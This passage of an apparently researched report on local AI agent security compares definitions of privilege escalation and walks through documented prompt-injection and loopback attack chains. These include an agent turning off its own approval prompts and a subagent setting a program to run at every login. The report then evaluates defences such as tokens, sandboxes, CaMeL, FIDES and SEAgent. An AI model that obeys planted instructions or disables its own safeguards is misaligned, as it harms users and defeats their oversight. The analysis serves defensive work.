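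The graph shows how techniques follow one another, whereas a network defender's graph shows particular machines and accounts. MITRE used it to find the techniques that recur, such as prompt injection, calls to the agent's tools and changes to its configuration. Knowing which techniques recur helps a defender decide what to work on first, but the graph doesn't show which of the defender's own agents can reach which files. A combined graph can also join steps from separate cases into a route that nobody has ever carried out from start to finish.

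MITRE's accompanying table has a row for privilege escalation but none for lateral movement, which was still new to ATLAS at the time. MITRE (2020) added it as a category in October 2025, according to the catalogue's July 2026 edition.

### What each source calls privilege escalation

These sources use "privilege escalation" for quite different things. In ATT&CK, MITRE defines it as gaining higher-level permissions on a system or network, such as an administrator's. Brodt and colleagues say they use the term differently, with "privilege" meaning the model's willingness to use an ability it already has. Schneier and colleagues compare a jailbreak to moving from a standard user account to an administrator's.

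That comparison is misleading for a local agent. A jailbroken agent may do things it would otherwise refuse, but its operating system account has the same rights as before, so it still cannot open a file that the account cannot open. Even without a jailbreak, an agent with full access to the computer can do great damage through actions it has never learned to refuse.

Brodt and colleagues don't strictly follow their own definition either. Of the 33 cases they list with privilege escalation, they describe only two as role-playing jailbreaks, but 12 as "control bypass". One of the 12 is the Copilot flaw that let the agent turn off its own approval prompts, which is much closer to gaining rights.

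ATLAS combines both meanings. It repeats ATT&CK's definition but lists jailbreaking under both privilege escalation and defence evasion. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak* explains that an attacker may jailbreak a model to get it to call tools. ATLAS lists those tool calls under execution, privilege escalation and lateral movement, so a count of its cases by category can include the same step several times.

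Two papers relate escalation to the confused deputy in different ways. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines a confused deputy as an agent that an attacker manipulates into misusing authority it legitimately holds. It uses "escalation" only for cases where injected text makes an agent acquire or use permissions beyond its task. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) treats the confused deputy as a means of escalation, and says the problem occurs when an agent is permitted to access a resource but its user is not. In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries and gets them because the agent may read the personnel database and the employee may not.

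Agentjacking shows how much the choice matters. In this attack, a stranger's false error report led a coding agent to run a program on a developer's computer.

| Source | What the term covers | Does Agentjacking qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE, ATT&CK | Gaining higher-level permissions | Yes, for the stranger, though the agent's own permissions don't change |
| Brodt and colleagues | Getting a model past its training or instructions | Yes, where the agent's instructions told it to ignore such text |
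| MITRE, OpenClaw table | Escaping from the agent's container to the computer | No, if the agent already ran on the computer |
| Ji and colleagues | Any action or message beyond the minimum for the user's request | Yes |
| *Delegation Without Trust* | Acquiring or using permissions beyond the task | Probably not, since fixing errors involves running commands; it would be a confused deputy |
| *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* | Confused deputy: using rights the user lacks | No, because the developer may run programs |

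The last definition suits a shared company assistant, where the person typing may be the attacker, but not a personal agent, where the user has every right in question. With a personal agent, the problem is that the attacker is a stranger who caused an action they had no permission to take.

A vendor's claim to have reduced privilege escalation could therefore mean that the model refuses more requests, the container is stronger or the agent has fewer permissions. Defenders need to know which, since only the last two would limit an attacker who doesn't need the model's cooperation.

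### Two chains on the seven stages

Two attacks already documented, the one-click flaw in OpenClaw and the unauthorised Cline release, show how well the kill chain describes real software.

| Stage | OpenClaw link flaw | Cline release |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The victim opens a link, and the dashboard sends its token to the attacker | A stranger's issue title enters the bot's prompt |
| Privilege escalation | No jailbreak; the token already carries administrator rights | Probably no jailbreak; the bot had permission to run commands |
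| Reconnaissance | None by a model | None known |
| Persistence | None shown | Altered files in the shared cache (inferred) |
| Command and control | None through prompts | None known |
| Lateral movement | From a web page to the gateway on the same computer | From the bot to the publishing job (inferred), then to developers through an update |
| Actions on objective | A command runs on the victim's computer | The update installs OpenClaw |

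The OpenClaw attack can be made to fit the table, but strictly speaking it isn't promptware. Brodt and colleagues limit the term to attacks that start with a prompt and exploit the model, whereas this attacker used the gateway's own interface without involving the model. AutoJack and the password guessing in ClawJacked fall outside the definition for much the same reason. A defender who worked only from the seven stages could miss most of the flaws in loopback servers.

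MITRE's scheme covers the OpenClaw attack better, since it has entries for the malicious link, the change of settings and the escape from the sandbox. It classes only the escape as privilege escalation, although the attacker had already gained most of their power when the gateway accepted a web page as an administrator.

The start of the Cline attack fits the kill chain well. An issue title is a clear case of initial access, and Brodt and colleagues allow for attacks that need no jailbreak because the model would perform the requested action anyway. After compromising the bot, the attacker probably continued with an ordinary software intrusion, using altered files and a stolen token instead of prompts. The same shift happens in several of the 36 cases. Once a prompt has led an agent to run the attacker's program, that program usually handles persistence and remote control without the model.

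### Credentials, chance and normal-looking activity

Schneider's main argument for a separate category is that the attacker steals no credentials. This is true of Agentjacking and of Schneider's leading example, the attack on Cline's Kanban board, but both chains in the table depended on stolen tokens.

Ordinary intruders don't always steal credentials either. ATT&CK includes "taint shared content", in which an intruder adds malicious code to a file on a shared drive and waits for another user to open it. The code then runs on that user's computer. An agent that plants instructions in a file for another agent does nearly the same. The Dispatch attack resembles hijacking an open session. Schneider is right that replacing passwords won't stop an attacker who never had one, but that was already true of these older techniques.

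A more substantial difference is that an agent may refuse planted text one day and follow it the next, which affects how to draw an attack graph. Brodt and colleagues describe the outcome of prompt injection as non-deterministic, whereas an SQL injection that works once will normally work again. The nearest equivalent in a network is a phishing message from a colleague's hijacked account, which works only if the recipient believes it. ATT&CK also counts this kind of phishing as lateral movement.

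The arrow belongs in the graph even if the attack rarely succeeds, because an attacker can try many times. A better model lowers the success rate, but the arrow remains unless the defender removes the tool it depends on. Failed attempts may help the defender, though, because an agent that recognises an injection can warn its user, as Claude often did in the ToolJack tests.

The difference between networks and agents harms detection most. An intruder with a stolen password may still stand out by logging in from an unfamiliar computer or at an odd hour. A hijacked agent acts from the usual computer, under the usual account, through a program that security software treats as normal. If the attack goes over loopback, its traffic never reaches a network monitor or a firewall between computers. Any barrier must be inside the computer, and MITRE accordingly recommends segmenting an agent's own components.

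Schneider says that traditional security controls "saw nothing" in Orca's demonstrations, but Orca doesn't report testing any. Schneider's advice is sounder than this evidence. It is to record, for each action, where the input came from, which tool the agent called, whether a policy allowed it, whether a person approved it and what the action changed elsewhere. Defenders can then look for departures from the agent's normal work, such as a cloud-security agent that suddenly queries personnel data. Like other monitoring, this works better for agents with a narrow job than for coding agents, and it is less useful where a harness doesn't keep track of where text came from.

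### Permission re-delegation between Android apps

Smartphones are a closer parallel than networks because programs with different privileges share one device, as the two agents do. Android gives each app its own permissions and lets apps send one another messages. *Permission Re-Delegation*, a 2011 paper by Felt, Wang and colleagues, describes what happens when an app with a permission performs a task for an app without it. The paper treats this as a special case of the confused deputy, in which the deputy's authority comes from a permission the user granted.

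The researchers examined 872 apps: the 16 that came with Android 2.2, 756 popular free ones and 100 popular paid ones. Of these, 320 (37%) were at risk, meaning they held significant permissions and had a background component that any other app could contact. Being at risk does not make an app vulnerable, so the researchers looked for working attacks on the 11 preinstalled apps in this group. They found 15 flaws in five of them, and their tool probably missed others.

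One of the five was the Settings app. When the user pressed a button to turn on Wi-Fi or location tracking, the app's interface sent a message to another part of the app, which accepted the same message from any app on the phone. The designers of OpenClaw's gateway made a similar mistake when they assumed that local callers were the user's own programs. In a random sample of 50 Android apps with public components, Felt and colleagues found only one that protected such a component by checking its callers' permissions at runtime.

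*Towards Taming Privilege-Escalation Attacks on Android* describes even closer parallels. Android's main permission checks did not cover confused-deputy attacks over a local network connection or pairs of apps that cooperated through the file system. Local agents have the same weak points in their loopback servers and shared files.

Felt and colleagues proposed a remedy called IPC Inspection (IPC stands for inter-process communication). When an app receives a message, the operating system reduces its permissions to those that it and the sender both hold. If R is the requesting app, D the deputy and Pₜ(D) the deputy's permissions at time t, then a message from R to D has this effect:

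Pₜ(D) = Pₜ₋₁(D) ∩ Pₜ₋₁(R)

An app without permission to turn on location tracking then gains nothing by asking Settings to do it. The reduced permissions also apply to a third app if the deputy passes the request on. The system normally handles such requests in a separate copy of the deputy so that they don't disrupt the user's own work. The prototype stopped all the attacks the researchers had built.

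Felt and colleagues deliberately left two gaps in the system. It does not reduce an app's permissions when the app receives a reply to its own request, even though a malicious reply could mislead the app. It also doesn't track requests that an app stores and carries out later. The researchers considered both cases uncommon, and feared that restricting replies would stop many apps from working.

AI agents commonly handle both replies to their own requests, such as an error report fetched through a tool server, and stored requests, such as a scheduled task. Ordinary apps mostly treat a reply as data, but a language model may follow instructions in it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes a related point about agents that take requests from other agents. These agents can become confused deputies, a problem that is not specific to AI, but language models are especially prone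 to it because developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever prompts them.

The Android remedy also depends on programs having separate permissions to compare. On a desktop computer, an agent, its tool servers and the code editor usually run under one account, so they share all of the user's permissions. A web page has far fewer permissions, and limiting an agent to those would stop most attacks but also prevent much of the agent's useful work. The system would first have to know that the request came from the page, which the vulnerable loopback servers failed to establish.

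## Authenticating the channels and separating the processes

A local server can check who is calling before carrying out a request, and an operating system can give the part of an agent that handles web content fewer rights than the user has. Neither defence depends on how well the model resists planted instructions. Vendors now ship both, but usually for only part of an agent, and in some products the user has to turn them on.

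### Secrets, origins and launch commands

A loopback server should check the origin of each browser connection and also require a secret from every caller. A local program can claim any origin, but it cannot guess a long random secret. If an attacker steals the secret, as in OpenClaw's one-click flaw, the origin check still blocks the attacker's web page from connecting.

*Streamable HTTP* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) is the part of the MCP specification that covers tool servers that clients reach through ordinary web requests. The July 2026 version requires a server to check the origin of every incoming connection. It recommends, but does not require, that the server authenticate all connections and, when running locally, listen only on loopback. The June 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025) set the same three rules at the same strength, so authentication was still not mandatory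 after a year of disclosed flaws.

The origin rule is also limited to MCP's web transport. OpenClaw's gateway, Cline's Kanban server and the vulnerable part of AutoGen Studio all took commands over WebSockets, so their developers could have followed the rule fully and still made the same mistakes.

The separate security guidance for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is stricter about local servers. It advises developers to let the harness start the server as a child process, which a web page cannot contact directly. If the server has to accept web requests, it should require a token or use a restricted local channel such as a Unix domain socket. Such a socket appears in the file system, so file permissions control which accounts can use it.

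A token protects a server only as long as the program that holds it is safe. The guidance describes a local proxy that starts tool servers on request, as MCP Inspector does. If an attacker runs a script inside the proxy's web interface, the script can take the token and use it to make the proxy start any program. The guidance therefore also recommends confining the programs that the proxy starts and requiring extra authorisation for dangerous commands.

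Tokens should also carry few rights at first and gain more only when an operation needs them. A narrower token in OpenClaw would have left the approval prompts and the sandbox in place.

A server can also refuse to let callers choose which program it starts, as AutoGen Studio's now does. Microsoft recommends a list of permitted programs, though this helps only if the list leaves out programs that will run any script. It also advises developers to treat anything a model can pass to a tool as if an attacker had written it.

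Users also add tool servers, sometimes with one click on a web page. MCP's guidance requires the client to show the exact launch command in full, warn that it will run code on the computer, and wait for the user's approval. This at least gives users who understand the command a chance to refuse it.

### Chrome's permission for local addresses

Browser makers have begun to add a check that works even if the local server has none. Under a proposed web standard called Local Network Access, the browser asks the user before a public website can contact the user's computer or other devices on the local network. MDN's *Local network access* lists separate permissions for the user's computer (loopback) and the local network, and includes WebSockets among the connections covered.

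Chrome introduced the prompt for ordinary requests in version 142, in October 2025, but web pages could still open local WebSockets without it. Chromestatus announced in *Intent to Ship* that Chrome 147 would close this gap for all users, and Visualware, a maker of network-testing software, confirmed in April 2026 that it had. The one-click flaw and ClawJacked both became public before this change, so Chrome would not have warned the victims. According to Chrome Platform Status, the permission is still in force in version 154, which extends it to downloads that continue in the background.

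Edge, Brave and Opera share Chrome's code and include the new check. According to Twingate, which sells remote-access software, in April 2026 Firefox applied similar restrictions only in test versions or when the user had chosen strict tracking protection. Visualware found no enforcement in Safari. People who use Firefox or Safari with ordinary settings still depend on the local server's own protections.

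An earlier version of the standard required the local server to opt in to requests from outside sites. *Local Network Access Standard*, a master's thesis (van Ieperen, 2026), reports that this caused compatibility problems and that the current version requires the user's permission instead. But users may not know what they are allowing, or even that a server such as Cline's Kanban board is running. The permission also covers all of loopback, so a site that has it for one local program can try others.

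Van Ieperen also visited the 45,000 most popular sites on a December 2025 list to measure how often sites contact local addresses. The thesis names about 70 that did, mostly to detect bots, to reach a program made by the site's owner, or because a developer had left in a test address. None of the 45,000 checked beforehand whether it had the permission, a check that would have let it explain the request to the user.

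Van Ieperen worries that needless prompts will teach people to allow everything. About one site in 640 would trigger the prompt, so most people should rarely see it, although a crawler may miss requests that come only after a login. The worry is more serious for developers, who often run local servers and have good reasons to let some sites contact those servers.

Employers can decide in advance which sites may use the permission. They can also opt out of the restrictions temporarily, so a company laptop may lack the protection its version of Chrome normally provides.

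Local Network Access does not reliably restrict a browser that an agent controls. Its permission prompt relies on a person to answer, and an automated browser may have nobody watching it. Some automated versions of Chrome therefore refuse local requests, but the agent's developer can change this because the program that launches the browser sets its permissions. Chrome's check also does not work in WebView, the component that Android apps use to display web pages. *Local Network Access (LNA) in WebView2* describes planned functions that would let a Windows app with an embedded browser control the permission itself.

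The check does not apply to tools that fetch pages without a browser. It is also unclear whether the check would have stopped AutoJack. If the test machine itself served the attacker's page, the request went from loopback to loopback, which the standard allows without permission.

### Separate accounts, containers and virtual machines

Microsoft lists a separate account, a container and a virtual machine as alternatives for a browsing agent, but they do not protect the same things. (A container is an isolated environment that shares the computer's operating system.)

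Programs running under different accounts on one computer share its loopback address, so a browsing agent with its own account could still contact the developer's local servers. The agent normally could not read the developer's private files, including one that holds a server's token. A separate account therefore works well only if the servers also authenticate their callers. A container or virtual machine normally also has its own loopback address, which would have stopped AutoJack's page from reaching AutoGen Studio even though that server did not require a secret.

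In its February 2026 analysis of OpenClaw, MITRE recommended segmenting an agent's components, but only as a remedy for poisoned memory. The recommendation addresses the weakness of a single agent that takes in untrusted text and carries out privileged actions from the same memory. MITRE listed remedies for container escapes and changes to the agent's configuration as still under investigation.

#### Codex

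OpenAI uses separate accounts for the commands an agent runs, not for its browsing. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex had no sandbox on Windows in September 2025. Users had to either approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or give the agent full access. By default, Codex's commands can now read almost any file, but they can write only in the project folder and cannot connect to the internet.

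OpenAI first tried to build this without administrator rights. That version could limit where commands wrote files, but it could block network access only by misdirecting programs that followed the usual proxy settings, which a hostile program could ignore. Windows Firewall could not target the agent's commands separately while they ran under the user's own account. OpenAI therefore created two extra accounts, and the firewall blocks network access for one of them. InfoQ (2026) described the redesign in June.

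The new design needs an administrator's approval at setup, changes permissions on the user's real folders, and adds two helper programs. OpenAI had to give the new accounts permission to read the user's files because developer tools need those files. The separation therefore limits what a hijacked command can change and where it can connect, but does little to limit what it can read, and Codex itself still runs as the user.

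When a task needs more than the sandbox allows, Codex in its on-request mode asks the user, according to OpenAI.

#### Claude Code

Claude Code also has a sandbox for commands, but it is off by default and is unavailable on Windows outside WSL2, a Linux environment that runs within Windows. Until the user turns the sandbox on, Claude Code relies on its permission rules and prompts, whereas Codex restricts commands unless the user chooses otherwise. If the sandbox is turned on but cannot start, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it.

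Anthropic describes limits similar to those in Codex. Commands can write to the project folder and a temporary folder, and need approval to connect to a new internet address. They can read most files on the computer, including stored credentials, unless the user lists the files to protect. By default, they cannot connect directly to servers running outside the sandbox on the same computer. Mac users can lift this restriction, but Anthropic warns that a local server without authentication could then act outside the sandbox on a command's behalf.

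The sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Claude's file and web tools follow permission rules instead, and local tool servers run with all the user's rights. To confine everything, the user has to run the whole agent in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox program, which can also confine a single tool server.

Some programs don't work in the sandbox, including many database clients and Docker, which manages containers. Users can exempt a program, which then runs with their full rights.

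#### Cloud sessions and separate browsers

Anthropic's Cowork separates more by default, since most sessions now run on Anthropic's servers. It can also give the agent its own browser inside the desktop app, with no access to the user's tabs, bookmarks or passwords (Anthropic, *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork*). This browser is on by default on most plans, but people who already use Claude in Chrome keep that as their default.

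Users can copy their logins into the new browser one site at a time. Banking, email and single sign-on sites stay out unless the user adds them. This reduces what a hostile page could do through the agent's browser. It would not have stopped the attack on Dispatch, which came from the user's own browser.

#### Identities for agents

Microsoft also proposes giving each agent its own identity, so that it doesn't act as the developer. Its Entra Agent ID service lets a company manage an agent's access separately from that of the person who runs it. Microsoft says this limits the harm from attacks like AutoJack. That is plausible for company services, where an administrator could let an agent read logs but not change domain records. A separate Entra identity would not have stopped AutoGen Studio from starting the calculator, because a program on a laptop gets its local rights from the operating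 system account it runs under.

Wiesen believes Windows offers no ready-made sandbox that suits a coding agent. Microsoft suggests Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, for one-off experiments, but it isn't available on Home editions.

### Settings that the agent cannot change

A sandbox gives little protection if the agent can edit the file that controls it. Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks commands from changing Claude Code's own settings, skills and hooks, even in folders they can otherwise write to. It also protects common editors' settings, shell startup scripts and Git's hooks. Users cannot exempt individual files from this protection. Codex similarly protects its own settings and Git's data within the project.

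Neither vendor's published list includes the other product's settings folder, which was the weak point in Kaplan's test. Developers who run both products should protect each one's settings files separately.

A company's administrator can use managed settings to require Claude Code's sandbox for all users, stop the program from starting without it, and prevent the agent from retrying a blocked command outside it. Developers can still add some exceptions unless the administrator locks those settings too. Requiring the sandbox also stops Claude Code from starting on native Windows, so a company with Windows laptops has to move those users to WSL2 or a container.

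Security also depends on which settings take precedence. Before version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, a file in a downloaded project could turn unsandboxed retries back on after the user had turned them off. The user's setting now takes precedence. If an administrator requires the sandbox, Claude Code also ignores project settings that would loosen it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes network rules for Codex that administrators set separately from the user's own. These rules cannot grant network access when the sandbox blocks it.

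### Approval where the requester cannot click

When an agent needs to go beyond its limits, a person has to decide whether to allow it. The Dispatch test showed that the approval prompt must appear somewhere the requester cannot reach, such as the user's phone or Claude Code's terminal, where a web page or browser extension cannot answer it.

An agent that controls the mouse and keyboard needs stricter separation, because it can click and type in ordinary windows on the same screen. Windows faces a similar problem when programs request administrator rights, so by default it shows the approval prompt on a separate desktop where ordinary programs cannot click.

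The prompt also has to contain enough information, which Dispatch's phone prompts for folder access do not. MCP's rule that the whole launch command must be shown is better, but it applies only when a user adds a server.

Few people can judge a long series of commands. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* tells users to watch for unexpected patterns rather than expect to check each one. Approval is more useful when it is reserved for a few serious actions. For example, Cowork asks before it permanently deletes files, even when the user has chosen to skip all other approvals.

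Standing approvals can allow more than the user intended. In Claude Code, a rule that approves a command also approves retrying it outside the sandbox, without a prompt. Someone who created the rule because the sandbox made the command seem safe may not expect this. Users can add a rule that requires a prompt before every such retry, or turn off the retries.

### Measures against the documented chains

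The table uses the causes that researchers and vendors reported. Where a cell lists several measures, each breaks a different link in the chain.

| Chain | Measure | Link it would have broken | Not enough on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Inspector | Secret token | The page's request to start a program | Listening only on loopback |
| Claude Code's editor extension | Secret token | The page's connection to the editor | A port that changes each time |
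| OpenClaw link flaw | Origin check; token with fewer rights | Use of the stolen token from a web page; switching off the prompts and sandbox | Secret token |
| ClawJacked | Origin check for all clients; random secret; user approval of new devices | The page's connection; the password guessing; the silent registration | A limit on guesses that exempts local callers |
| Cline's Kanban server | Origin check or secret token | The page's connection to the board | Better resistance to prompt injection |
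| AutoJack | Authentication; launch details fixed on the server; browsing in a container or virtual machine | The page's connection; its choice of program; its access to the developer's loopback address | Separate account for the browsing agent |
| Dispatch | Approval only on the phone | The script's approval of its own request | Origin check or signed-in session |
| Copilot's approval setting | Settings the agent cannot write | The change that turned off the prompts | Approval prompts |
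| Claude Code and Codex in one project | Settings no agent can write | One agent's change to the other's limits | A sandbox that leaves the project writable |
| Agentjacking | No outgoing connections by default | The download of the attacker's program | Origin checks and tokens |

A proper check on the connection would have prevented all six loopback flaws. These checks add little work for users, since their own programs can read and present the token automatically. The last four chains are harder to prevent because the measures that stop them also restrict what users want the agent to do.

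### Connections that users want

People install these agents to work on their files with their tools and accounts, and vendors design for that. OpenAI rejected Windows Sandbox for Codex, even though Wiesen considered it a much stronger barrier than the alternatives, because Codex had to work directly on the user's code and tools. Windows Sandbox provides a disposable desktop, which would have needed its own setup and a link back to the real one. Anthropic's separate browser is less useful without the user's logins, so Anthropic lets users add them.

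Anthropic acknowledges that isolating Cowork in the cloud "doesn't limit what Claude reads or does". Restrictions on outgoing connections from the sandbox do not apply to Claude's web search, its page-fetching tool or tool servers, all of which can bring text from strangers to the agent.

A shared folder can undo much of a sandbox's protection. In most of the escapes that Cohen and colleagues reported, a trusted program outside the sandbox ran or loaded what the agent had written. The exemptions in Claude Code carry a similar risk, since an exempted program may act on project files that the agent has changed.

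Anthropic suggests giving Cowork a dedicated folder instead of broad access, and keeping backups. That works for a report or a spreadsheet, but a coding agent has to change the project itself, and the developer will normally run the modified code outside the sandbox.

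## Separating the part that reads from the part that acts

A sandbox cannot keep a coding agent away from the project it is supposed to change. Some researchers therefore split the agent into a part that reads and a part that acts. They assume that an attacker will eventually mislead any model that reads web pages, so they don't let that model choose actions.

Suppose a user asks a local agent to summarise a web page and add the summary to a notes file. The page contains hidden instructions to change a settings file and send a private document to a stranger. In an undivided agent, the same model reads the page and decides which tools to call. If the model follows the hidden instructions, the harness runs the resulting tool calls just as it runs the one that updates the notes.

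### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting the work between two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. A controller, an ordinary program, passes material between them.

In the notes example, the privileged model requests the page, and the controller fetches it and stores it under a label such as "variable 1". The privileged model then requests a summary of variable 1. The controller gives the page to the quarantined model and stores the summary as variable 2. The privileged model instructs the controller to add variable 2 to the notes. The privileged model never receives the text of the page or the summary, so the hidden instructions cannot lead it to access the settings file or the private document.

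The page can still influence the summary, so a hostile page might, for example, persuade the user to paste private data into a website. Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" for this reason and because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. One programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would also undo the protection. The pattern makes one exception, for answers the controller can check, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories.

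### Plans that track where data came from

Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich found another weakness in the pattern and designed CaMeL (2025) to fix it. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes their example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting. Bob's address is in the meeting notes, so the quarantined model has to extract it. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, that model may return the attacker's address, and the privileged model will send the document there without seeing the address.

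A local agent would have the same weakness if the user asked it to save the summary under the page's title. A hostile page could supply a title that points to the settings file, and the agent could then overwrite that file, much as Hardy's compiler overwrote the bills when a user gave it their file name.

CaMeL handles a request in five steps:

1. The planner, a privileged model that sees only the user's request, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
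2. An interpreter built for the purpose runs the program line by line.
3. Where a line requires reading untrusted text, the interpreter calls a quarantined model, which has no tools and must answer in a set format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter attaches tags to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. An address taken from an untrusted email counts as untrusted too.
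5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. It might send email freely to known addresses and ask the user about any other.

CaMeL calls these tags capabilities. Unlike Hardy's capabilities, which grant permission to use a file, these tags describe data, and the policy determines what is permitted.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with an ordinary sandbox. If the sandbox permits email, a misled agent can still send private data in a plausible message. CaMeL, by contrast, checks where the data in each call came from. The paper also criticises the choice of Python, whose flexible features make it hard to prove anything about a program before it runs, and recommends a smaller language designed for security.

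Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe Microsoft's FIDES, which tracks data in a similar way but doesn't need a complete plan at the start. It gives each piece of data two labels, one for integrity (trusted T or untrusted U) and one for confidentiality (public L or secret H). Anything derived from several sources gets the most restrictive label among them:

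T ⊔ U = U and L ⊔ H = H

The confidentiality label can also be a list of permitted readers. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read text based on both.

FIDES can enforce two basic policies. The first allows an action with serious consequences only if the decision to take it rests on trusted data. The second allows data to be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read it. A policy can also treat the parts of a call differently, such as by requiring a trusted recipient for a message but allowing untrusted text in its body.

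FIDES hides data in variables only when reading it would make the conversation's label more restrictive, because reading even one web page directly would make all the planner's later decisions untrusted. The planner can query a quarantined model about hidden text and get back a yes or no, or a choice from a list. In the notes example, the user might want the summary filed in one of two places depending on the page's topic. A hostile page could cause the wrong choice but could not add a third option.

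These guarantees cover data that the agent passes on directly. An attacker who can observe which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still learn a little about what it read.

### Labels on commands and files

CaMeL and FIDES work best with tools whose effects are clear in advance, such as sending an email. A command on the user's computer may start programs and open files that are not named in it. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extends label tracking to such commands. Its Linux prototype, from Microsoft and the CISPA research centre, monitors what a command does instead of trying to predict it.

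FLOWSH runs each command in a sandbox, notes every file the command opens and every server it contacts, and combines their labels with the label of the agent's conversation. It holds the command's file changes in a separate layer until the command ends. If the policy allows all of the changes, FLOWSH applies them to the real files. Otherwise, it asks the user to accept or reject them together. FLOWSH can't undo a network request, so it checks each one before sending it.

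FLOWSH also stores the label with the file, so a later command that reads the file inherits the restrictions, even in a new conversation. This addresses a problem that Dabirsiaghi and He et al. found in existing harnesses, which lose track of where data came from.

The table applies the three designs to the notes example. The split agent follows Willison's original pattern, and the label-tracking agent uses the policies from Kim and colleagues' tests.

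| Action | Undivided agent | Split agent | Label-tracking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the summary to the notes | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, and the notes become untrusted |
| Change the settings file, as the page instructs | Allowed if the model obeys | Impossible, since the planner never reads the page | Needs approval |
| Send the private document to a stranger | Allowed if the model obeys | Impossible, for the same reason | Needs approval |
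| Put false information in the summary | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Leave instructions in the notes for a later session | Possible | Possible, with no record of their origin | Possible, but the label restricts what they can cause |
| Follow the page's setup steps at the user's request | Allowed | Impossible unless the planner knew the steps beforehand | Allowed, with approval for steps that break the policy |

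The label-tracking agent permits more than the split agent because it restricts harmful effects rather than reading. However, under the tested policies, an agent that has read untrusted text can still change most of the project folder without approval, except for protected files such as Git's hooks. FLOWSH marks the changed code as untrusted, but the developer's own tools outside the sandbox ignore that mark and will run the code.

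### Separate compartments for applications

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) divides an assistant by application instead of by task. Each third-party app runs in its own process, called a spoke, with its own model and memory. A central hub receives the user's request, plans which apps to use and carries all messages between them. Ordinary code at each end checks that a message has the declared format. The user has to approve any message that contains free text unless an earlier permission covers it. The hub also warns the user when one app's request to another does not fit the hub's plan.

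If a web reader and a file editor were separate apps, a hostile page could mislead the web reader, but the web reader would have to go through the hub to change a file. The design does not try to prevent an attack within a single app, so it would do little for a coding agent that fetches pages and edits files as one app.

The hub is also a weak point. Ji and colleagues planted instructions in a database that the agent searches for background information. Between 43% and 55% of the attacks succeeded when the hub read the results, depending on the type of harm, compared with 3% to 6% when a spoke read them. The attacks through spokes succeeded because IsolateGPT sometimes handed intermediate steps to a general-purpose spoke without checking its permissions closely.

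### SEAgent's mandatory rules

Ji and colleagues built SEAgent to cover a wider range of attacks, and they start from a formal definition of privilege escalation. Let q be the user's request and T_q the smallest set of actions that fulfils it. The actions include messages between agents as well as tool calls, along with the details of each. An agent a escalates its privileges if, at any point, it takes an action τₐ outside that set:

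τₐ ∉ T_q

They derive five ways for an attacker to cause this, one for each kind of input or action in their model:

1. A malicious user gives the agent harmful instructions directly.
2. A tool returns text that contains instructions.
3. A database that the agent searches contains them.
4. One agent sends another a message that makes it misuse its rights, which is a confused deputy attack.
5. An untrusted agent from a third party misuses its own tools.

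SEAgent cannot apply the definition directly because nobody knows T_q in advance. Instead, it uses mandatory access control, in which fixed rules override the agents' decisions. During each request, it builds a graph of the users, agents, tools and databases involved, with an arrow wherever information passes from one to another. Each tool has labels for what it acts on (local data, an outside service or a physical device), whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive it is, and whether its output is trusted or personal. Agents and databases have simpler labels.

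Before a tool call, SEAgent looks for forbidden paths in the graph. One rule blocks any moderately or highly sensitive tool from writing or executing after an outside source has supplied unvetted text. Another stops an untrusted agent from reaching any but the least sensitive tools, directly or through other agents. In a case study, a third-party search agent asked a smart-lock agent to open the front door. SEAgent found the path from the search agent to the lock and blocked the call. Other rules cover poisoned databases and emailing personal data. A malicious user's instructions stay within that user's separate context.

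SEAgent clears its graph and the agents' conversations after each request, so an old web search does not make every later action suspect. If a new request depends on earlier material, a separate model retrieves that material and its origin, and SEAgent restores the old connections to its graph.

The rules only approximate the definition. An agent that deletes the wrong file has gone outside T_q, but no rule applies if the agent read nothing untrusted. In the notes example, if the file editor counts as moderately sensitive, the rule on unvetted text would block the update the user asked for. If the editor counts as low-sensitivity, the rule would also allow changes to the settings file, unless someone added a condition on file names. SEAgent labels whole tools, whereas FLOWSH can distinguish one file from another.

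When no rule matches, SEAgent allows the action. OpenClaw and Semantic Kernel had to replace their lists of forbidden operations with lists of permitted ones after researchers found gaps, and SEAgent's rules could have similar gaps.

### Rights for agents created at run time

SEAgent's labels are fixed beforehand, which suits agents and tools that someone has installed and examined. But agents also create subagents as they work. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorised, and a subagent may receive its parent's tools and credentials with nothing to show why it needs them.

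*When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) demonstrates the problem in OpenClaw. A subagent created to tell jokes about history also followed a file-reading rule that had been given only to the main agent. Another subagent, which did not need the command line, made a program executable and set it to start at every login.

They propose a registry that records a subagent's rights when its parent creates it. For a subagent b with role ρ(b), the registry enforces

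Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b))

where τ gives the tools and data that each role needs. Nobody can change the entry afterwards, and a parent cannot grant rights that it lacks. Only a subagent's direct parent or the main agent can terminate it. DelegateGuard would also stop a subagent from exceeding its parent, but here the role can reduce the rights well below the parent's.

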